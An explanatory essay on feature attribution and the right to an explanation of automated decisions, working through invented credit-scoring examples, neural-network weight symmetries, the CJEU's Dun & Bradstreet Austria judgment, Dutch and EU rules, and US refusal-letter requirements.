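# Explaining a model's decision by its most important inputs, and why a list of weights is not an explanation

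## Features, weights and contributions

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Such a model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as a loan application into a yes or a no. A computer fits the details of the rule to past cases, instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Each input is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a region of an image or a sentence of text. The numbers the computer adjusts during this fitting, called training, are the model's weights, or parameters. A credit model may have a dozen weights and a large language model billions. For one output, a feature attribution method gives each feature a contribution, which is a number for its share in that output, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down.

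The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls methods local if they explain individual predictions. A prediction here is the model's output for one input, whether or not it concerns the future. Global methods describe how the model behaves across a whole dataset, and *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, from the same textbook, recommends them for debugging a model or understanding the general mechanisms in the data. "This lender cares a lot about debt" is a global statement, and it can be true without explaining why the lender refused a particular applicant.

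People often use "attribution", "explanation" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines a model's interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation is the broad category, which includes examples, rules and statements of what would have led to another outcome. Attribution only splits one prediction into one number per feature.

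Instead of explaining a decision, a lender could hand over a weight dump, the complete list of the model's weights without interpretation. A weight dump leaves nothing out, and for small models there is a reasonable case that it is enough. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced one of the most widely used attribution methods. Rousseeuw (2024) is less sure. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* questions how anyone can tell which terms of even a simple formula were mainly responsible for a given result. This difficulty appears even in a model with three weights.

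### A refused loan

An invented lender scores each application like this:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on debts, and missed payments are a simple count. The lender approves any score of 0 or above. This is a linear model, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One applicant has an income of 35, a debt ratio of 50 and no missed payments:

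0.04 × 35 − 0.05 × 50 − 0.8 × 0 = 1.4 − 2.5 − 0 = −1.1

The lender refuses the application. Suppose it then sends the applicant the three weights. The applicant would naturally look for the largest, which is the 0.8 on missed payments, sixteen times the weight on the debt ratio. They would conclude that missed payments caused the refusal, even though they have never missed one.

Multiplying each weight by the applicant's own value is better, but it gives +1.4 for income, as if income had helped, because any income above zero adds to the score. Whether an income of 35 helps or hurts depends on the reference input, or baseline, it is compared with. Here the baseline is the average applicant, who in round figures has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments, and so a score of 0.5. A feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value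 and the average value.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 0.04 | 35 | 50 | −0.6 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | −0.05 | 50 | 30 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −1.6, which is exactly the gap between the applicant's −1.1 and the average applicant's 0.5. Sarpong and Commey describe this as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target: contributions should sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. (A different baseline would split the same refusal differently, which becomes a practical problem in refusal letters.)

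Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula, weight times distance from the average, as the special case of their general method for linear models whose features are independent of one another. Their printed corollary contains a small error, or is at least misleading, because it sets the starting value, to which the contributions are added, to the model's constant term. The lender's formula has no constant term, so the total would be −1.6 instead of the actual score. The starting value has to be the average prediction, 0.5, as in the paper's general definition.

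The feature with the largest weight, missed payments, does not help explain this refusal. Missed payments still matter to the model, because a single one would lower the applicant's score by 0.8 points, as much as a 16-point rise in the debt ratio. The contribution of 0 is local to this applicant, who matches the average on missed payments, while the weight of −0.8 is global and applies to every applicant.

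A second defect of weights is that their size depends on units. If the lender records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight on income has to shrink from 0.04 to 0.00004 to keep the scores the same. The applicant's term is still 0.00004 × 35,000 = 1.4, the contribution is still −0.6, and no decision changes. If the lender records income in hundreds of thousands, the weight becomes 4, by far the largest of the three, again with no change to any decision.

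The same thing happens in real formulas. Rousseeuw gives one for predicting a car's horsepower, with a weight of 2.466 on top speed in miles per hour, −13.13 on length in metres and 0.063 on engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length seems to dominate, but if displacement is measured in litres, its weight becomes 63. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model of wages to 534 records from a 1985 US survey. Union membership gets the largest weight, at 0.117 in absolute size, against 0.035 for a year of work experience. But union membership is a yes or a no, while experience in the survey runs from 0 to 55 years. When each weight is multiplied by the typical spread of its feature, experience comes out roughly ten times as influential as union membership.

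That correction, usually called standardising, solves the problem of units, but it still yields a global ranking, which doesn't show which feature mattered for one worker. The ranking can also be unstable. Age and experience rise together in the wage data, so the data do not determine how to divide the effect between them. When the guide refits the model on different portions of the records, one of the two weights comes out positive and the other negative, and which one is positive changes between fits.

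Contributions work on less tidy data too. Rousseeuw fits a model to 1,000 German loan applications, using the loan's size, duration, interest rate and purpose, the number of clients responsible for repaying it, and the main client's sex and age. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. All her contributions are above average except the one from a high interest rate, and the model puts her chance of success above 90%. The second is a young man who wants a larger loan for longer. Most of his contributions are negative, and his predicted chance is 48%. Rousseeuw plots the contributions side by side, in the same units as the total, and suggests that a lender could use the plot to explain a refusal to the client.

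### What would have changed the decision

The contributions show that the debt ratio lowered the refused applicant's score more than income did, but not how far the ratio would have to fall for the invented lender to accept the application. They measure distance from the average applicant, and the lender's threshold lies elsewhere. Reducing the debt ratio to the average of 30 would remove the largest contribution, but the score would still be −0.1 and the lender would still refuse.

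A counterfactual explanation fills the gap by stating what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For example, a lender might say, "We refused because your debt ratio was 50%. At 28% we would have approved." At 28%, the arithmetic is 0.04 × 35 − 0.05 × 28 = 0. The idea comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000. The paper's definition holds every other variable constant and changes values as little as possible, to find the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

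The meaning of "as little as possible" depends on how we measure distance. The applicant could also get to 0 with an income of 62.5 and the old debt ratio, or with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 32. Which of these is closest depends on how many thousands of dollars count as equal to one percentage point of debt ratio, so the problem of units comes back. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open. They think several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the theoretically nearest one, since some variables are easier to change than others.

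Holding everything else constant can mislead as well. The debt ratio is debt costs divided by income, so a pay rise lowers it. If the applicant's debt costs stay at $17,500 a year, an income of about $47,000 is enough for approval, whereas the strict counterfactual, which holds the debt ratio fixed, requires $62,500. Both figures are correct for the lender's formula, but only the lower one fits how the applicant's finances move. Wachter and colleagues say that their counterfactuals do not rest on knowledge of causes, and they suggest changing linked variables together where that makes the alternative more realistic. The same caution applies to contributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference, and that reading these as the effects of real-world changes requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

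Lenders also have a reason to dislike this openness. Rousseeuw shows that if the young man with the 48% chance had the full equation, he could raise his predicted chance to 89% by saying that the loan is for a used car, asking for fewer months, and getting his mother to fill in the form.

### The same score from a network

Most of the models that people struggle to explain are neural networks, which put intermediate steps between the features and the output. Each of these steps is a hidden unit. It multiplies the features by its own incoming weights, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

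ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds these up to get the output.

A network with two hidden units can reproduce the lender's score. Unit A has the formula's three weights, unit B has the same weights with their signs reversed, and the output is A minus B. For the refused applicant, unit A's total is −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0, and unit B's total is 1.1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. For the average applicant, unit A yields 0.5 and unit B yields 0, so the output is 0.5. The output matches the original score for every applicant because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any z. The lender now has eight weights instead of three and makes the same decisions.

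The eight weights are not the only ones that will do.

| Weight dump | First unit: incoming (income, debt ratio, missed payments) | First unit: outgoing | Second unit: incoming | Second unit: outgoing | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04, −0.05, −0.8 | 1 | −0.04, 0.05, 0.8 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Units swapped | −0.04, 0.05, 0.8 | −1 | 0.04, −0.05, −0.8 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Second unit rescaled by 10 | 0.04, −0.05, −0.8 | 1 | −0.4, 0.5, 8 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

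Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. In the last row, unit B's total for the applicant is 11 instead of 1.1, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general version for a network with one hidden layer. If a unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a, replacing them with αw, αb and a/α leaves the function unchanged.

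Any reading of the dump that relies on the order or size of its entries therefore relies on something arbitrary. More generally, *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity that changes while the function stays the same is a property of the chosen weights, not of what the network has learned. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), anyone can choose among d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) of a layer of d hidden units and freely set d scaling factors, all without changing the function. Ten units already allow 3,628,800 orderings.

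*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists some odder ways to rewrite a network without changing its output. One is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Another is to add a unit with any incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. So the lender could add a third unit with a weight of a million on income, which would be the largest number in the list of weights but have no effect on the output.

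Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have even more of this freedom. Their main component, attention, compares two sets of transformed inputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that one can apply any invertible matrix to the weights that produce one set and undo it in the weights that produce the other without changing the output.

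Sorting the units in a fixed order and scaling each one's incoming weights to a standard length would remove much of this arbitrariness, but not all of it in the lender's network. Zhao and colleagues survey several methods that do roughly this. For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that swaps and positive rescalings are typically the only changes that preserve the function. The exceptions come almost entirely from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which the lender's network relies on. Adding a bias of 2 to unit A and −2 to unit B, then subtracting 2 from the output, leaves its scores unchanged.

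But a tidied dump would help the applicant no more than the three-weight formula did. That formula had no hidden units to swap, and its largest weight was still on the wrong feature. Larger networks have the further problem that their single weights seldom stand for anything a person could name.

The contributions do not change under any of this rewriting. They depend on the lender's function and the baseline, so −0.6, −1.0 and 0 are correct for the formula and for every network in the table. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance as a requirement, meaning that models that compute the same function should get the same attributions. Some methods that work backwards through a network's internal steps violate it.

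### Two tests, and who is asking

Two tests apply to every case that follows. The first is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. "We refused you because of your income" is easy to read, but it is unfaithful if income is given as the only reason, because with an average income of 50 the applicant's score would be −0.5 and the refusal would stand. The full list of weights is completely faithful, since anyone with a computer can use it to reproduce each score. The second test is whether the person who gets the explanation can use it, and the list of weights does badly on that test.

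Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation usually has to be faithful to the model, but that faithfulness is rarely enough. A counterfactual can be completely faithful but useless if it depends on people changing their age. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, may correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found but add nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. They make one exception to the need for faithfulness, for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

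Which explanation is useful depends on who asks for it. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for a refused applicant: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change next time. They doubt that a layperson could use the internal state of a modern model, with its millions of interlocking variables, for any of these. The contributions help with the first aim, and the 28% figure helps with the last. Contesting the decision may require other information, such as the 50% figure itself, which the lender may have wrong.

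A doctor who sees a model's warning has a patient to treat and no authority to retrain the model, so an explanation has to help the doctor decide what to do now. A developer can change the weights or the training data and wants to find out whether the model has picked up something it shouldn't have, so access to the weights helps. A regulator cares about the rule across all applicants. It is right to tell this applicant that missed payments contributed 0, but a regulator who saw only that contribution would miss the heaviest penalty in the formula.

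Researchers evaluate faithfulness much more often than they test explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 (its answers matched their own on 88% of a small sample). Of these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, a small group that may have favored these methods. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, at 71%, spread over 16 techniques. Only 12% had run a user study, 44% did not know how to evaluate an explanation, and 44% had trouble explaining the results to end users.

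## A refused phone contract in Vienna: when a formula is not an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had reached that result, and the dispute eventually got to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU's judgment in case C-203/22, sets out what a company must tell someone in her position.

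CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then at least let the person express a view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which has no binding force of its own, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to one existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that it did not. Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, arguing that the information has to be good enough for people to exercise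 their other rights with it.

The Austrian data protection authority sided with CK. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, citing trade secrets, and in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. So she sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide what information the company still had to give her.

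That court noticed a contradiction, which was worse than the lack of detail. The score CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### Equal weighting

"Equal weighting" describes the weights and nothing else, so it has the same defect as the invented lender's three weights. Suppose that a scoring company turns an applicant's date of birth, address and sex into points from 0 to 100, takes the average and requires a score of 50. (The numbers are invented, but CK's data did include all three.)

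| Factor | Weight | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1/3 | 90 | 60 | +10 |
| Address | 1/3 | 15 | 60 | −15 |
| Sex | 1/3 | 30 | 60 | −10 |

The applicant scores 45 and fails, while someone with 90, 60 and 90 points scores 80 and passes under the same equal weights. The contributions show that the address lowered the applicant's score most, which the applicant could not have worked out from the weights.

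The whole formula would not help much either, because here it is just an average of three numbers. The useful information is in the tables that turn a birthday or a street into points.

### What the expert wanted

According to the CJEU's summary, an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the precise intervals within which different data get the same value. The intervals matter because a scoring table may treat everyone aged 40 to 49 alike, or every address in one district. Without knowing the intervals, CK could not tell whether the company had put her in the right one.

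With all of this she could redo the calculation. But a company could produce a formula that fits her score and nobody else's, so the expert also asked for comparison cases. The CJEU describes them as a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the company with the same rule. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General, whose opinion advises the CJEU but does not bind it, gives the number in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised. The Vienna court saw a difficulty in this because those profiles belong to other people, who also have data protection rights.

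The expert argued that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and the rules for assigning values, and that she could not contest it without understanding it. The list would give the invented applicant the 90, 15 and 30 points but not the baseline, which is the average of 60, although the comparison cases would supply a rough one.

### The judgment of 27 February 2025

The CJEU started with the wording, which differs between the official languages. The Dutch version of "meaningful" is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "significant", while the English and German words can mean both understandable and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both. The information must therefore cover the procedure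 and principles by which a company uses personal data to get a result automatically. Article 12 of the GDPR also requires it to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The Court also considered the purpose of the right, since people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. From this and the preamble, it concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it gave for them. In paragraph 58, it added that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is a legal version of the requirement that explanations be faithful.

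Under paragraph 59, a company can't satisfy the right merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not relieve the company of the duty to explain. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used, so a company with a complicated model has to write a separate explanation.

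Paragraph 62 suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The Court also dealt with the two conflicting scores. CK has a right to see the profile the company produced for the phone operator, because a company's own conclusions about a person are personal data too. If that profile differs from the equally weighted result she received, the company must explain the difference.

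### Checking the answer

The Vienna court asked, among other things, whether CK must receive enough information to check that it is accurate. Advocate General Richard de la Tour thought so. He wrote that the person must be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he also thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms, because information that only a specialist can follow is not meaningful to the person who asked.

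These two positions are hard to combine, because it is difficult to see how CK could verify that a method produced her score without being able to run it. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help, but accepted that sometimes they would not be enough.

The CJEU's answer is narrower. CK can use the ordinary right of access to check that the data about her are correct, and she can demand an account of the procedure the company applied. The judgment does not require that she be able to test whether the account is true.

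I think the expert had the better of this part of the argument, and the best evidence is Dun & Bradstreet's own conduct.

It gave CK a readable result that did not match the one behind the refusal. A plain-language account of a procedure is just as easy to write if the procedure never ran. With the formula, her own values and the score the operator received, CK could have found the mismatch in a few minutes of arithmetic.

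The Court's argument about understanding is the stronger one. Most people cannot use a scoring formula, and even the simple average above explains nothing by itself. The Court also objects only to the "mere communication" of a "complex" formula, and Richard de la Tour says explicitly that a company may volunteer the algorithm if the company adds information that makes the decision understandable. CK's inability to read a formula herself matters less than it seems, because she had a lawyer and could have shown it to a statistician. Giving the person a short explanation, and giving the full calculation to whoever checks it on their behalf, would meet both concerns.

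The judgment allows something like this, but only through the data protection authority or a court. If a company believes that the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's data, paragraphs 74 to 76 require it to hand that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austria had a law that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a country can't fix the outcome of the weighing in advance.

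The duty may have a gap, because it applies to information that the company owes to the person, and a company could argue that it never owed the formula. However, Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority demand any information it needs for its work, so it can still get the formula if it decides to investigate.

### The legal case for counterfactuals

Although the Court did not use the word "counterfactual", paragraph 62 comes close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. They thought the GDPR did not clearly oblige companies to explain how their models work internally, and that people could get much of what they needed without such an explanation. A company can find a counterfactual by changing the inputs and watching the output, so it doesn't have to explain the internals to a layperson, and it reveals little that a competitor could use.

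The invented applicant would have passed with an address worth 30 points instead of 15. A man with the same birthday and address would also have passed, with 90 points for sex and a score of 65. The applicant cannot act on the second statement, and Moshkovitz and colleagues consider that kind of counterfactual useless. But it is much more valuable than the first for contesting the decision. In a Finnish case cited by the Dutch data protection authority, a lender automatically rejected a man, who then asked for an explanation. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The case set off a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

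The weakness is that the company chooses which variation to report. A company that mentioned only the address would be telling the truth but hiding the more serious problem. The applicant could not easily detect this, since the only direct test is to apply again with different facts. Small changes in the inputs can also produce quite different counterfactuals. Paragraph 62 allows national courts to accept a counterfactual, but it does not guarantee that one will always be enough.

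### Later rulings in Austria

On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a separate complaint from 2018. PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade publication, reports that a credit agency had answered a request for information with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. The court disagreed, because other companies relied heavily on the agency's scores. PPC Land attributes this rule to CK's case, but the CJEU had established it in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. The agency had also claimed that no scores for the complainant existed, but the proceedings showed that it had sent some out in 2016 and 2018. It pleaded trade secrets but never submitted the material it said was secret, despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

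The data protection authority went further in a September 2025 decision that the privacy group noyb (2025) published. It found that a credit agency had failed to give meaningful information about the logic of its automated "RiskIndicator". It also found that calculating the score and passing it on had violated the complainant's right under Article 22.

According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (VwGH), held in June 2026 that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm are not, on their own, personal data. It set aside a finding that the bureau had to disclose them. This could make a score harder to check, since a person may get their own data without the figures the bureau combined with them. In another ruling the same day, the VwGH (2026)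 appears to tie the right to an explanation to the existence of an automated decision under Article 22. A credit report counts as such a decision if it plays a decisive part in someone else's decision, so CK would still qualify.

### The Dutch draft

The Dutch data protection authority has made the most detailed attempt to turn the judgment into instructions, in 31 pages of draft guidance that it opened for consultation in April 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft describes two levels of explanation. Organisations should always publish a general explanation, usually before any decision, that gives the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should also give a personal explanation that covers the data they used, the weight of the factors in that decision, the intermediate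 steps such as scores, and the link between the data and the outcome.

The explanation must also be concise, so the regulator recommends presenting this detail in layers. The person first sees a short overview of the decision, their rights and the data that mattered most, and can click through to the rest. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reproduces an example of bad wording, in which a lender tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most impact.

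The regulator sorts models by how easily people can follow them. Its example of an easy model predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. For harder models it discusses counterfactuals and feature attribution, including LIME, which fits a simple imitation of the model around one case, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. It is not very optimistic about either approach, and cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information.

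The regulator thinks that no technique yet gives a sufficient explanation for the most opaque models, so an organisation must establish whether it can meet its duties before using one. If the final guidance keeps this position, it would probably stop organisations from using some models for fully automated decisions of any importance.

Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count as explaining its decision. In the regulator's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not describe how the system produced it. The regulator said at a May 2026 workshop, listed in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that it planned to publish the final guidance later that year.

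### Credit law and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws add further rights. The first, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The consumer would be in a stronger position than CK was, because they would not have to show that a computer decided alone. But the directive probably would not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes continuing services that people pay for in instalments as they receive them, such as an ordinary phone subscription.

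The second is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR is that a human may have made the final decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

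It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because in July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act. These sections now apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is outside Chapter III and the amendment does not change it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

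But the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is postponed. Article 86 can be read as referring directly to the list, which would mean the right exists now, or as depending on the classification, which would mean it has to wait. AI developers' duty to supply instructions that help users interpret a system's output is also postponed, so a lender that has to explain a decision before December 2027 may lack the information to do it.

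The amended Article 111 may matter more in the long run. High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A private credit bureau that keeps its old scoring system unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, and a person in CK's position would have to rely on the GDPR.

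## Refusal letters for credit and the short list of reasons

US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, well before most of them used machine learning. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended in 1976 to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for since 2011. Under section 1002.9, a lender that turns down a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give its reasons or offer to give them on request. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the "principal reasons", meaning the main factors behind the refusal. It is not enough to say "you did not meet our internal standards"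 or "your score was too low".

The CFPB's official commentary on the section, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons, but the agency considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

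Many lenders use a score together with fixed rules or a loan officer's judgement, and the CFPB says the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If a loan officer refuses an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. These are fairly strict requirements of faithfulness, but they apply only to which factors the lender names, and a refusal letter can meet all of them in a dozen words.

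### From a score to four phrases

The lender has to get from a number to those few words. Suppose an invented model, larger than the one in the earlier loan example, scores an applicant 0.98 below the baseline, and the lender computes these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | −0.30 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 |
| Time at current address | −0.20 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.18 |
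| Late payments, last 6 months | −0.15 |
| Late payments, last 12 months | −0.15 |
| Late payments, last 24 months | −0.15 |
| Years with the bank | +0.40 |

This step loses information unless the model is linear. In a complex model, a high debt ratio may be harmless for someone with a high income but serious for everyone else. One number per feature cannot express that, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two features. The most common rule is Shapley values, which a later section explains.

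Next, the lender groups related features. Taken one by one, the four largest negative contributions are income, debt ratio, time at address and recent applications, and late payments do not make the list. But the three late-payment features overlap, since a payment missed last month counts in all of them. Together they contribute −0.45, the largest negative contribution of any factor. Grouping corrects the ranking here, but it hides which period mattered, and therefore whether the applicant could improve the score by waiting six months. It also lets the lender influence the ranking through the choice of groups. If the lender merged the debt ratio and recent applications into "use of credit", that group would contribute −0.43 and overtake income.

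Ranking the groups then discards the size of each one's effect. Late payments hurt the application more than twice as much as time at address, but the letter simply lists both. It also omits the positive contribution, because it gives only reasons against the applicant. The applicant doesn't learn that their years with the bank helped more than their income hurt, and might close the old account before applying elsewhere.

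The letter is cut to four reasons: late payments, income, debt ratio and time at address. They summarize the refusal well because they account for 1.20 of the 1.38 points the applicant lost. If forty small contributions of similar size had caused the refusal, any four would summarize it poorly, and the applicant could not tell this from the letter.

Finally, the lender puts the reasons into words, often using the CFPB's sample notification forms. Form C-1 includes phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". These phrases leave out the applicant's own values and how much income would have been sufficient. US rules don't require the kind of counterfactual that the EU's highest court was willing to accept in CK's case.

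The same letter may also contain a second list. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that used a consumer's credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the principal reasons for the refusal. They explain why a credit bureau's score was low, but the lender may have refused because of something that isn't in the bureau's file.

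### Two baselines and two main reasons

The reasons in a refusal letter depend on the baseline used to choose them. The CFPB does not require any one method for choosing reasons from a scoring system, but it describes two that comply. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of applicants who were at or slightly above the minimum passing score. In a linear model, the shortfall on each factor is its contribution measured from that average.

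The refused applicant in the earlier example scored 1.1 points below the pass mark of 0. Suppose that applicants at the pass mark have an average income of $60,000, an average debt ratio of 48% and no missed payments. With income in thousands of dollars, their average score is 0.04 × 60 − 0.05 × 48 = 0.

| Feature | Applicant | All applicants (average) | Contribution | Applicants at the pass mark (average) | Contribution |
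|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 50 | −0.6 | 60 | −1.0 |
| Debt ratio | 50 | 30 | −1.0 | 48 | −0.1 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.6 | | −1.1 |

The main reason changes from the debt ratio to income, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both methods comply with the regulation. Since only two contributions are negative, a lender could name both factors under either method. But a lender using the pass-mark average could reasonably leave out a contribution of −0.1 and name income alone. The applicant would then not learn that cutting the debt ratio to 28% would also have been enough to get the loan.

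The result also depends on which applicants are at the pass mark. Without missed payments, an average score of 0 means that their average debt ratio is 0.8 times their average income. If those averages are 32 and 40, the refused applicant's contributions are −0.2 for income and −0.9 for debt, and the debt ratio is the main reason again. The two contributions are equal, at −0.55 each, when the average income at the pass mark is 48.75. Above that, income is the main reason, and below it the debt ratio is. So a change in the mix of people who apply could change the stated reason for refusing the same applicant.

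The pass-mark baseline seems the better choice for a refusal letter, because its contributions add up to the 1.1 points the applicant was short. The total of −1.6 from comparing with all applicants includes the 0.5 by which the average applicant clears the pass mark, which is irrelevant to the refusal. That comparison can also fail to produce a reason. If the lender raised its pass mark to 1.0, someone with an income of 55, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments would score 0.7 and be refused, despite being average or better on every factor.

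A practical argument for using the average of all applicants is that it rests on more data and does not change when the lender moves its pass mark. The group near the mark may be small, and it changes whenever the mark moves. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method. Because the two approved methods can disagree about the main reason, this standard is not demanding. The lender also does not have to tell the applicant which baseline it used.

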